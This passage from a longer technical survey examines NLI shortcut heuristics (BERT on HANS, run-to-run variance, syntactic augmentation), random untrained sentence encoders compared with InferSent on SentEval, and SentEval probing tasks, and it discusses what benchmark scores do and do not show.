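The strict overlap rule can explain very little of an accuracy of 84%, because its condition holds for only about 2,400 of the 392,702 training pairs (0.6%). McCoy and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for this rule, when they suggest that high scores on NLI test sets may come from heuristics like these. Looser uses of word overlap may contribute more.

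### One hundred copies of BERT

The strict rule matters so rarely in MultiNLI that two models could treat it in opposite ways and still get the same score. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and only the random starting weights of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples differed.

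| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, lexical overlap wrong | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence wrong | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent wrong | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Swapped subject and object | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |

(Accuracies are in per cent. The last three rows are subtypes of the lexical overlap pairs. A prepositional pair has a premise such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and the hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager".)

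On MultiNLI, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average, and all 100 copies labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly. Yet one copy rejected two thirds of the swapped sentences, while another accepted all of them.

A rough calculation shows why the MultiNLI score cannot identify the better copy. If exceptions to the overlap rule are as rare in the evaluation set as in the training set, it contains six or seven of them, and a copy that got them all right would score only about 0.07 percentage points higher than one that got them all wrong. The 100 scores span 1.2 points, so other differences between the copies would hide this advantage. A larger evaluation set of the same kind would reduce the noise but not increase the advantage. Choosing a copy for its grasp of word order requires examples in which word order decides the answer.

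BERT's original score of 16% on the HANS lexical overlap pairs came from one run, and another run could have produced 5% or 40%. A comparison of two architectures based on one run each may therefore reflect luck. The training software can also change the HANS score. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT with two training programs. The average MultiNLI accuracies were 83.7% and 84%, but the HANS accuracies were 54% and 69%.

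*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) took the five copies that did best on the lexical overlap pairs and the five that did worst, then blended the weights of pairs of copies in varying proportions. Blends of two heuristic-following copies worked well, while blends across the two groups tended to work poorly. This suggests that training settles into one of several separate solutions, and that the training data does not determine which.

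### A missing feature or an unused one

A model can fail on swapped sentences because its encoder does not represent who did what to whom, or because its classifier ignores that information even though the encoder represents it. Both problems produce the same wrong label but need different remedies. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, called the first explanation the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the second the Missed Connection Hypothesis.

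There was already some evidence for the second. The HANS study cites Yoav Goldberg's finding that the same pre-trained BERT predicts subject-verb agreement well. That task requires a model to tell the subject from the object, which is also all it needs to handle the swapped sentences that BERT got wrong.

Min and colleagues derived a test from the two explanations. If BERT has the feature but does not use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to show that word order matters, and BERT should improve on other constructions too. If BERT lacks the feature, it should need many examples and improve only on the construction it has seen. They took hypothesis sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled such pairs neutral and added 101, 405 or 1,215 of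 them to the training set.

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, accuracy on HANS's swapped sentences rose from 19% to 100%. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on all lexical overlap cases where the heuristic fails rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on prepositional phrases rose from 41% to 89%, although the added examples did not target that construction. MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Adding sentences with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement did not come only from learning that overlap is unreliable.

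The spread of the improvement to other constructions is the best evidence here that the encoder already had a feature it was not using, because fine-tuning on 1,215 examples is unlikely to have built a general grasp of subjects and objects from nothing. The repair lowered accuracy on the pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer. On passives, it raised accuracy only from 1% to 13%, and adding passive sentences to the training data did even less. Min and colleagues suspect that the feature is missing for this construction.

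In the HANS study, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, covering all thirty templates, to the training data, and BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. But when they withheld the passives labeled entailment and kept those labeled non-entailment, BERT got all of the withheld ones wrong. It had probably learned to associate passive premises with non-entailment, a new shortcut of the kind InferSent seemed to pick up from its extra training.

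The fixed templates also complicate a more direct measurement. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, and it scored 32.4% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail. They then used HANS labels to fit a new linear boundary to the vectors that BERT passes to its classifier. The new boundary separated entailment from non-entailment with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 56.2% when they shuffled the labels. Most vectors from both classes were in the region that the original classifier labels entailment, but the two classes were separated within it.

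Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder represents the necessary information but the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. That may be right, but every HANS template has a single label, so a boundary fitted to HANS could succeed by recognising the thirty templates. The experiment with added examples avoids this problem because its examples came from MultiNLI sentences with words and structures different from those in HANS.

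Delbari and Pilehvar also removed the overlap cue from the training data by deleting MultiNLI examples until the three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. Accuracy where the heuristics fail rose to 48.8%, but accuracy where they work fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, and the overall HANS score fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. Removing the cue did not teach the model the correct rule, and a few hundred swapped sentences helped much more.

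### HANS scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still reproduce BERT's failure on HANS seven years after it was first reported. In *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts in training data, BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails. The best method for weakening the shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

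Larger models do better, but how they learn the task matters as much as their size. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two open language models with seven and eight billion weights on part of MultiNLI. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, prompted GPT-4o to do the task without fine-tuning. The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of Bhargava and colleagues for RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT.

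| Model | How it learned the task | MultiNLI | HANS, all | HANS, heuristics wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | 90 | 82 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned on part of MultiNLI | 92.0 | 69.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on part of MultiNLI | 92.8 | 72.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction only | 91 | 82 | not reported |

All four classifiers scored between 90% and 93% on MultiNLI, but their HANS scores differ by up to 12 points. Llama and Qwen answered "entailment" for more than half of the pairs where the heuristics fail. Their small training sets may be part of the reason. Bhargava and colleagues cite evidence that models overcome the heuristics by slowly learning from the few HANS-like exceptions in MultiNLI, and a small sample contains fewer of these. Gao and colleagues also stated the intended rule in words and used it as a training signal,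 which raised the two models' scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, found the same trade-off in commercial models. Fine-tuning on NLI raised the models' scores on data like the training data but sharply lowered their scores on other data. So the shortcuts in crowd-written NLI data remain a problem even for models that already do the task well before fine-tuning.

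Models that work from instructions alone have largely stopped relying on lexical overlap, the simplest heuristic. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4 correctly classified every pair on which the lexical overlap rule fails. It scored 73.5% on the pairs for the subsequence rule and 80.0% on those for the constituent rule, but only 54.3% on a set that targets the negation cue, compared with 85.6% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4 is now well behind the strongest models, so current models may do better.

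They do show that success against one shortcut does not carry over to others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) argues more broadly that a fair evaluation needs several test sets that differ from the training data, because results vary so much between them.

A HANS score can also rise for a bad reason. When Min, Yang and Wein gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which pushed the model towards "non-entailment", the right answer for half of HANS, including all the hard cases.

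Newer datasets also contain these cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers. A BERT trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so the machine-written hypotheses contained the same kinds of cues in a stronger form.

Researchers can design datasets to contain fewer of these cues. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset built in rounds to defeat the models of the time, classifiers that see only the hypothesis do poorly, but in the last two rounds the full models, which also see the premise, did hardly better. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests how well a rule based only on word overlap can guess the labels. The rule's F1 score, which balances wrong answers against missed ones, was 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard part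 of the filtered data.

### From sentence pairs to sentence embeddings

In these HANS tests, BERT and its successors read the premise and the hypothesis as one input, so they are not sentence encoders. The vector that Delbari and Pilehvar analysed represents the pair. A sentence encoder has to embed each sentence before any comparison, so the embedding must include who did what in case a later task needs it. Evidence that BERT encodes this information when it reads a pair does not show that a sentence embedding contains it, even one made with BERT.

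Bhargava and colleagues tested models that encode the two sentences separately. They averaged BERT's output vectors over each sentence and gave a classifier the two embeddings, their difference and their elementwise product, much as InferSent does. With BERT frozen, accuracy was 57.2% on MultiNLI and 51.3% on HANS. When they trained BERT as well, MultiNLI accuracy rose to 76.5%, but HANS accuracy stayed at 51.3%, about chance. An ordinary BERT that reads both sentences together reached 84% on MultiNLI and 69% on HANS with the same training program.

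These scores do not show whether the feature was missing or unused. The classifier learned from MultiNLI, where few examples contradict the overlap rule, and Bhargava and colleagues did not test whether adding swapped sentences would help the separate encoders recover. For InferSent, however, Ettinger and colleagues probed the embeddings and found no usable information about who performs an action, which suggests that the feature was missing. InferSent succeeded after training on the Comparisons pairs, so its architecture can hold some features of this kind.

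If a frozen encoder's embeddings contain the feature a classifier needs, a few hundred well-chosen examples may be enough to train a new classifier to use it. But if the encoder gives "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" the same embedding, only changing the encoder can help. Training on added examples repaired BERT, but it changed BERT's weights as well as the classifier's, which SentEval's protocol does not allow.

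## Untrained encoders that nearly match trained ones

InferSent starts from GloVe word vectors, which already hold a good deal of information about meaning, so its downstream scores reflect both the word vectors and the network trained on top of them. To measure the two contributions separately, Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, put a network with random, untrained weights on top of pre-trained word vectors and evaluated it on SentEval.

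### Three random encoders

Their simplest encoder is a random projection. A matrix W of random numbers, with 4,096 rows and 300 columns, turns each word vector e_i of 300 numbers into a vector of 4,096. Pooling then merges the vectors of all the words into one embedding:

h = pool(W e_i),

where pool takes, for example, the mean or the maximum over the words in each position. Suppose word vectors have two numbers, a sentence has the words (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W has the rows (0.5, −0.2), (−0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6). The words become (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4, 0.6), and max pooling gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). Reordering the words changes nothing, so this encoder is as blind to word order as a plain average.

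The random LSTM is the same kind of network as InferSent's, but its weights stay at their random initial values. It processes the sentence word by word, so its output depends on word order.

The echo state network also reads word by word, blending its previous state with a random function of that state and the new word. Its designer scales the random weights so that the influence of earlier words fades, and one setting controls how much of the previous state carries over. Wieting and Kiela ran it in both directions and took the maximum over the states, as InferSent does.

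Each random-encoder result is an average over five sets of random weights. Settings such as the type of pooling were tuned for each task on held-out data, so the results depended partly on the labels. Using the same settings for all tasks gave similar results.

### Why longer embeddings are easier to classify

A random encoder can beat averaged word vectors without learning anything, partly because its embeddings are longer. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable in a space with more dimensions. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on) can put each class entirely on its own side. Take N points in d dimensions with no special alignments, such as three points in a plane lying on one line. The share of all possible two-class labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

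P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) · Σ_{k=0}^{d} C(N−1, k),

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. For three points on a line, P(3, 1) = (1 + 2)/4 = 3/4. A single cut fails on two of the eight labellings, the ones where the middle point differs from both outer points. In a plane, P(3, 2) = 1. In general the share is 1 as long as N is at most d + 1, and it is exactly one half at N = 2(d + 1).

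SentEval's product-review set has 3,775 sentences. With 300 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate half of the possible labellings of 602 points, but almost none of the possible labellings of the reviews. With 4,096 dimensions it could separate all of them, including random ones, so separating the training sentences would not show that an embedding captures sentiment. Only accuracy on new sentences can show that, and it rises with dimension only if the extra dimensions help the classifier find a pattern that also holds for those sentences.

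The theorem also requires the extra dimensions to contain something new. Moving three points from 0, 1 and 2 on a line to (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) in a plane lets a straight line cut off the middle one. Moving them to (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4) doesn't help, because they still lie on one line. A random projection with mean pooling has the same problem. If m is the average word vector, the embedding is W m, and a linear classifier with weights w computes

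w · (W m) = (Wᵀw) · m,

which a classifier on the original 300 numbers could have computed too. On single-sentence tasks, then, any gain in separability has to come from a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum or updating the state of a recurrent network.

### Results at 4,096 dimensions

Wieting and Kiela compared the random encoders with Skip-Thought and with a version of InferSent that they retrained with the same GloVe vectors the random encoders used. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the ten SentEval tasks, and the average over all ten. Two of the ten are similarity tasks scored by correlation, which is multiplied by 100 before averaging.

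| Encoder | Dimensions | Product reviews (CR) | Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | Entailment (SICK) | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 79.5 | 91.9 | 82.7 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 78.7 | 91.9 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| InferSent, retrained | 4,096 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
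| Skip-Thought | 4,800 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 79.5 | 82.4 |

On average, InferSent scores 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder on each task, and Skip-Thought scores 0.4 points lower. Choosing the best of three random encoders for each task slightly favors the random encoders, but InferSent leads the echo state network alone by only 1.8 points. InferSent beats averaged word vectors by 4.7 points, and random encoders beat them by about 3 without any training.

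An untrained random projection scores 82.7% on SICK, which covers about half of InferSent's published 6.8-point lead over Skip-Thought. That lead is therefore weaker evidence for training on entailment than it looked, since the random encoder has never seen an entailment pair and ignores word order. However, Skip-Thought used older word vectors than the other encoders, and Wieting and Kiela suspected that it would have done much better with newer ones.

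Wieting and Kiela concluded from these results that much of the power of sentence embeddings seems to come from the pre-trained word vectors, which even a random encoder can use.

Small technical choices can also matter nearly as much as training. Programs process sentences in batches and pad the short ones with empty positions. The original InferSent included these positions in its max pooling, and its published score on product reviews was 86.3%. The retrained version, which leaves the padding out, scored 83.4%. Some of this 2.9-point drop may come from retraining, but it is nearly as large as the retrained version's 3.4-point lead over the best random encoder.

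### Results at 24,576 dimensions

If longer embeddings help, random encoders can easily be made longer. Wieting and Kiela increased them sixfold, to 24,576 numbers. To keep the comparison even, they used a random projection to stretch the finished InferSent and Skip-Thought embeddings to the same length. The averages over the ten tasks are:

| Encoder | Original size | 24,576 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
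| Random projection | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| Random LSTM | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Echo state network | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| InferSent, retrained | 84.5 | 83.4 |
| Skip-Thought | 82.4 | 80.7 |

At this size the untrained echo state network has a higher average than InferSent, but InferSent would be slightly ahead without one task, relatedness ratings for SICK sentence pairs. Stretching InferSent's embeddings lowered its correlation on that task from 88.5 to 79.5. The comparison also favors the random encoders. Stretching a finished embedding is a linear step, so it adds nothing that a linear classifier on single sentences can use, while the larger random encoders apply their nonlinear steps to more random features. In practice, a user would keep InferSent at 4,096 dimensions, where its average of 84.5 is still the highest in the table.

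Larger embeddings also take more storage. At four bytes per number, embeddings for a million sentences take up about 98 gigabytes with 24,576 numbers each and 16 gigabytes with 4,096.

The larger echo state network beats the original InferSent on four of the ten tasks. On question-type classification, it scores 92.2% to InferSent's 90.8%. Scores on most tasks rose as the embeddings grew from 512 to 24,576 numbers, but the random projection seemed to overfit on SICK entailment and on a similarity task. Potash's hand-written vectors also lost accuracy when he lengthened them, but he had added pure noise, while each number in a random encoder's output depends on the words in the sentence.

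### Size as a hidden advantage

Longer embeddings improve scores for trained word vectors as well as for random encoders. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) trained word vectors of increasing length on Wikipedia, averaged them into sentence embeddings, and tested these on six of SentEval's single-sentence tasks. Scores rose with length, quickly at first and then more slowly.

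Published encoders produced vectors of very different lengths, including 512 numbers for Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, 700 for Sent2Vec, which averages learned vectors for words and short word sequences, and 4,096 for InferSent. Researchers usually compared them with averaged word vectors of 300 numbers. Eger and colleagues found that the Universal Sentence Encoder and Sent2Vec had little or no advantage over averaged word vectors of the same length. So part of the apparent progress in modelling sentences came from using longer vectors.

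Eger and colleagues traced the effect of embedding size to SentEval's choice of classifier. A linear classifier gains more from extra dimensions than one that can build its own combinations of the inputs. The classifier can also affect comparisons between trained encoders. In one study they cite, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network raised the scores of an encoder trained on several tasks by 3.4 points and InferSent's by 2.2. They recommended reporting results with both classifiers and comparing only embeddings of similar size.

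### Reading a downstream score

These results give a simple way to read a score. The part that training the encoder accounts for is

gain from training = score of the trained encoder − score of a random encoder,

where both encoders have the same number of dimensions, use the same word vectors, and feed the same classifier, tuned in the same way. Each condition removes one rival explanation. Without equal dimensions, the difference includes the effect of size. Without the same word vectors, it includes their quality, which probably hurt Skip-Thought. Without the same classifier, it includes how well each embedding happens to suit the classifier.

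On product reviews, averaged word vectors score 78.6%, the best random encoder of InferSent's size scores 80.0%, and the trained InferSent scores 83.4%. Training therefore adds 3.4 points, which removes about one in six of the random encoder's errors. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 83.4% alone. On the task of telling subjective from objective sentences, InferSent scores 92.6%, the same as the best random encoder of its size.

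A small gain may also be due to chance. The question-type test set has only 500 questions, so InferSent's 2.0-point lead amounts to ten questions. For two of the three random encoder designs, the score on that task varied by about a point from one set of random weights to the next. Averaging over several sets takes little compute because these encoders need no training.

Wieting and Kiela recommended using a random projection, or a randomly initialised copy of the encoder being tested, as the standard baseline instead of averaged word vectors.

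### Whether the tasks are too easy

InferSent, a trained encoder, still beat the best random encoder by at least two points on five of the ten tasks, and trained encoders had a clearer advantage on some probes of sentence structure. A defender of trained encoders can therefore argue that the small gains show a weakness in the tasks. Wieting and Kiela quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who popularized random features in machine learning and thought the success of these features could mean either that they are powerful or that the problem "was trivial."

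The random projection ignores word order, so it could never get more than 50% on the Comparisons pairs about who is more cheerful than whom. Yet its average over SentEval's ten tasks is only 2.7 points below InferSent's. Tasks on which an order-blind encoder comes this close can provide little evidence about whether an encoder represents how words combine.

A gain of 1.7 points does not show that training taught InferSent almost nothing, because it may have learned things that none of the ten tasks test. The comparison undermines the claim that high SentEval scores prove an encoder good in general, but it doesn't prove that high-scoring encoders are bad. Wieting and Kiela, like Eger and colleagues, concluded that the field needed harder tasks, on which good word vectors alone would not be enough.

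### Random baselines for transformers

Almost nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the transformer models that have replaced InferSent. Studies since 2020 have used random weights in several ways, mostly to answer other questions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) comes close. It takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of emotion in a dead fish. One of its experiments averaged BERT's output vectors over each of 1,000 film-review sentences, at every layer, and trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment. It then did the same with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If b of the 100 random copies score at least as high as the real BERT, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

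p = (1 + b) / (100 + 1).

Every layer of the real BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. The later layers showed an upward trend, so the test might have found a difference with more sentences.

Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, got a very different result with GPT-2, an early language model. A linear classifier on its features labelled the sentiment of tweets with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 57.8% when GPT-2 had random weights. The test set had only 59 tweets, but the gap is about 17 of them, too many to attribute to chance. The two experiments used different models, texts and amounts of data, so they don't show which result is typical.

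Both also differ from Wieting and Kiela's design in randomising the whole transformer, including its word vectors. The difference in score between the trained and random models therefore includes everything the trained model learned about individual words. A random network's output still carries information about which words a sentence contains, as *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) points out, and that may be enough for a task like sentiment.

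Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, went further and removed the network as well. They gave each of BERT's word pieces a random vector of 768 numbers, the same length as BERT's own, and averaged these over a sentence. Two long random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between two such averages mostly reflects shared words. For sentences of n and m different words, with k in common, it is roughly k/√(nm). This measure of overlap had an average correlation of 50.3 (out of 100) with human similarity ratings, which rose to 66.4 when common words were given less weight. BERT's own vectors, with their best processing, scored only 3.4 points higher than that.

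In clustering, or grouping short texts by topic, the results depended heavily on the dataset. Random vectors beat BERT 70.6% to 59.9% on question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, probably because a few keywords identify the topic. On news articles, random vectors scored 43.4% and BERT scored 86.8%. An average over several datasets would hide that one of them can be solved by matching words.

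Other recent work uses "randomly initialised" to describe models that are then trained. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compares starting points for a model with 308 million weights on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The model averaged 60.4 on the multilingual tasks when it started from a pre-trained language model and 45.2 when it started from random weights. Both versions went through the same embedding training, so the 15-point difference measures the value of pre-training, and the score of an untrained encoder is still unknown.

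In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) matched models more strictly, building pairs with the same number of weights, embedding length and training data. One model in each pair learned to fill in masked words and the other to predict the next word. Next-word models had previously made better embedding models, but in the matched pairs they did worse, scoring 52.9 against 54.8 for the larger English models. A next-word model that had already learned from about 10 trillion words and word pieces, some 500 times as much text, scored 57.6 after the same embedding training. Okada and colleagues therefore credit the earlier advantage mainly to pre-training. Like Eger and colleagues' work on size, this shows that researchers can credit a difference between two models to the wrong feature.

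*MTEB(por) — Random Baseline Encoder*, a completely untrained entry in a Brazilian Portuguese version of MTEB, assigns each text a random vector unrelated to its words. Its scores show what to expect from chance alone, and a task on which real models barely beat it cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. It is a much weaker baseline than Wieting and Kiela's random encoders, which start with good word vectors.

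The closest equivalent for a transformer would keep the model's learned word vectors and randomise only the layers above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this in another experiment, which predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers lowered this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, with a clear lead only near the end of the network. Running the same comparison on MTEB's tasks would show how much of a leaderboard score comes from the layers above the word vectors.

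## Ten probing tasks set against downstream scores

Probes test a frozen embedding for one known property each, so they can show whether an encoder learned something in training that the downstream tasks miss. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built ten probes and ran them on a large set of encoders alongside the downstream tasks. The probes later became part of SentEval.

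### How the probes work

The sentences have 5 to 28 words and come from the same book collection that Skip-Thought was trained on. An automatic parser supplied their grammatical structure. Each probe has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. That is enough to train a small neural network as the classifier, which can also find properties that a linear classifier would miss. The classifier's only input is one sentence embedding.

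| Probe | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which length range does the sentence fall into? | 6 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 chosen words does it contain? | 1,000 |
| Bigram shift | Are two neighbouring words in the wrong order? | 2 |
| Tree depth | How many levels does its grammatical tree have? | 8 |
| Top constituents | Which sequence of phrases makes up its top level? | 20 |
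| Tense | Is the main verb past or present? | 2 |
| Subject number | Is the subject of the main clause singular or plural? | 2 |
| Object number | Is the direct object singular or plural? | 2 |
| Semantic odd man out | Has a random noun or verb replaced an original one? | 2 |
| Coordination inversion | Are two joined clauses in the wrong order? | 2 |

For word content, the classifier gets a sentence's embedding and has to pick which of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains. Each sentence contains exactly one of them, such as "eyed" in "She eyed him skeptically". A typical altered sentence in bigram shift is "What you are doing out there?". In semantic odd man out, one altered sentence replaces "ploy" with "spoonful" in a question about whether something was real or a ploy.

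Conneau and colleagues tried to block the easy ways of solving each probe. In odd man out, the replacement word and its neighbours form pairs about as frequent as the original pairs. A classifier that used only single words and word pairs scored 39.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Deep grammatical trees usually belong to long sentences, so the tree-depth data includes long sentences with shallow trees to break that link. For tense and number, the verb or noun that decides the answer never appears in both the training and the test sentences, so memorising it does not help a classifier.

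Other words in a sentence can still reveal the answer. In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence. Averaged word vectors therefore score 89.1% on tense, although they don't encode which verb is the main one. The classes are also less balanced than the paper states. Always choosing the most common class scores 20.0% on sentence length and 17.9% on tree depth, compared with 16.7% and 12.5% if the classes were equal in size.

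Each probe has an estimated ceiling. Where the parser supplied the labels, one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences by hand, and the ceiling is the share that the parser got right. For the three probes with altered sentences, crowd workers judged 1,000 of them. The estimates are rough. The ceiling for tense is 85.0%, which is lower than the score of the averaged word vectors. Sampling error may be one reason, since a sample of 200 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the classifier may also have learned some of the parser's mistakes.

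### One network with three kinds of training

Conneau and colleagues trained three network designs on seven tasks each and also tested each design untrained. The clearest comparison uses InferSent's design, a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling, on top of fixed word vectors. They trained one copy on NLI with about a million sentence pairs and another on English-to-French translation with about two million, and left a third with its random weights. The table gives the three copies' accuracies in per cent.

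| Probe | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Translation | NLI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 71.7 | 100 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 87.3 | 100 |
| Bigram shift | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 65.1 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 41.6 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 70.5 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 85.0 |
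| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 80.3 | 86.5 |
| Odd man out | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 85.0 |

The NLI encoder scored below the translation encoder on nine of the ten probes and below the untrained network on all ten. Yet it was the best of the network's eight versions on seven of the eleven downstream tasks, including product reviews (86.7%, compared with 81.1% for translation and 78.2% untrained). It matched or beat the untrained network on every downstream task, with an average lead of 4.2 points. The downstream scores alone would suggest that NLI training improved the network, while the probes alone would suggest that it did damage.

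Conneau and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that translation teaches a network more about grammar, while the downstream tasks depend more on shallower features. Word content is the one probe on which NLI clearly beats translation, and knowing which words a sentence contains helps a lot in sorting reviews. This fits the earlier finding that a random projection, which ignores word order, comes close to InferSent on SentEval.

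The translation encoder also beats the NLI encoder on nine probes when the bidirectional LSTM uses its last state instead of max pooling, and on eight when the network is convolutional, meaning that it processes short stretches of words at a time. But whether NLI training improves on an untrained network depends on the design. With the last state, training raises six probe scores and lowers four, and in the convolutional network it raises nine. The untrained network beats the NLI encoder on every probe only with max pooling, the design in which untrained scores are unusually high.

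After NLI training, the three designs reach almost the same accuracy on SNLI: 83.5% for the convolutional network, 84.0% with the last state and 85.3% with max pooling. On word content, the same encoders score 29.2%, 47.3% and 87.3%. This extends the result of the hundred BERT copies to sentence embeddings, because encoders that do almost equally well on the task they were trained on can differ greatly in what a classifier can read from their vectors.

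### The conflict over untrained networks

*No Training Required* reports the same ten probes for Wieting and Kiela's 4,096-dimensional random encoders, their retrained InferSent and Skip-Thought.

| Probe | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | Skip-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Word content | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
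| Bigram shift | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Tree depth | 33.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 39.5 |
| Top constituents | 71.3 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| Tense | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Object number | 79.3 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Odd man out | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Coordination inversion | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

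Here InferSent beats the random LSTM on all ten probes except word content, whereas in the other experiment NLI training lowered every score. InferSent's lead is small, about two points on average, and it trails the untrained echo state network by almost six points on bigram shift, which depends entirely on word order. Still, the two papers' results conflict on whether NLI training adds to or removes from what an untrained network provides.

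Most of the disagreement comes from three probes. The untrained LSTM scores 73.3% in one paper and 49.7% in the other on odd man out, 70.6% and 55.2% on bigram shift, and 46.2% and 35.6% on tree depth. The two papers' scores on sentence length are nearly equal.

The type of classifier does not explain the gap. When Conneau and colleagues replaced their small neural network classifier with logistic regression, the untrained network still scored 73.0% on odd man out, and the NLI encoder still scored below it on all ten probes. The two papers also use different word vectors (fastText and GloVe), but averaged vectors of both types score between 54% and 56% on odd man out in other tests. The networks differ in size too, with two layers of 512 units in one and 4,096-dimensional embeddings in the other, but a larger random network would not normally do worse.

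In the first paper, seven of the eight max-pooled LSTMs, all but the NLI encoder, score between 73.2% and 73.6% on odd man out, whether they were trained to translate, parse, copy sentences or predict the next sentence, or were not trained at all. The eight LSTMs that use the last state all score between 49% and 56%. If the score measured a grasp of meaning, such different kinds of training would be unlikely to give results within half a point of each other, so the scores more likely come from something the max-pooled networks share.

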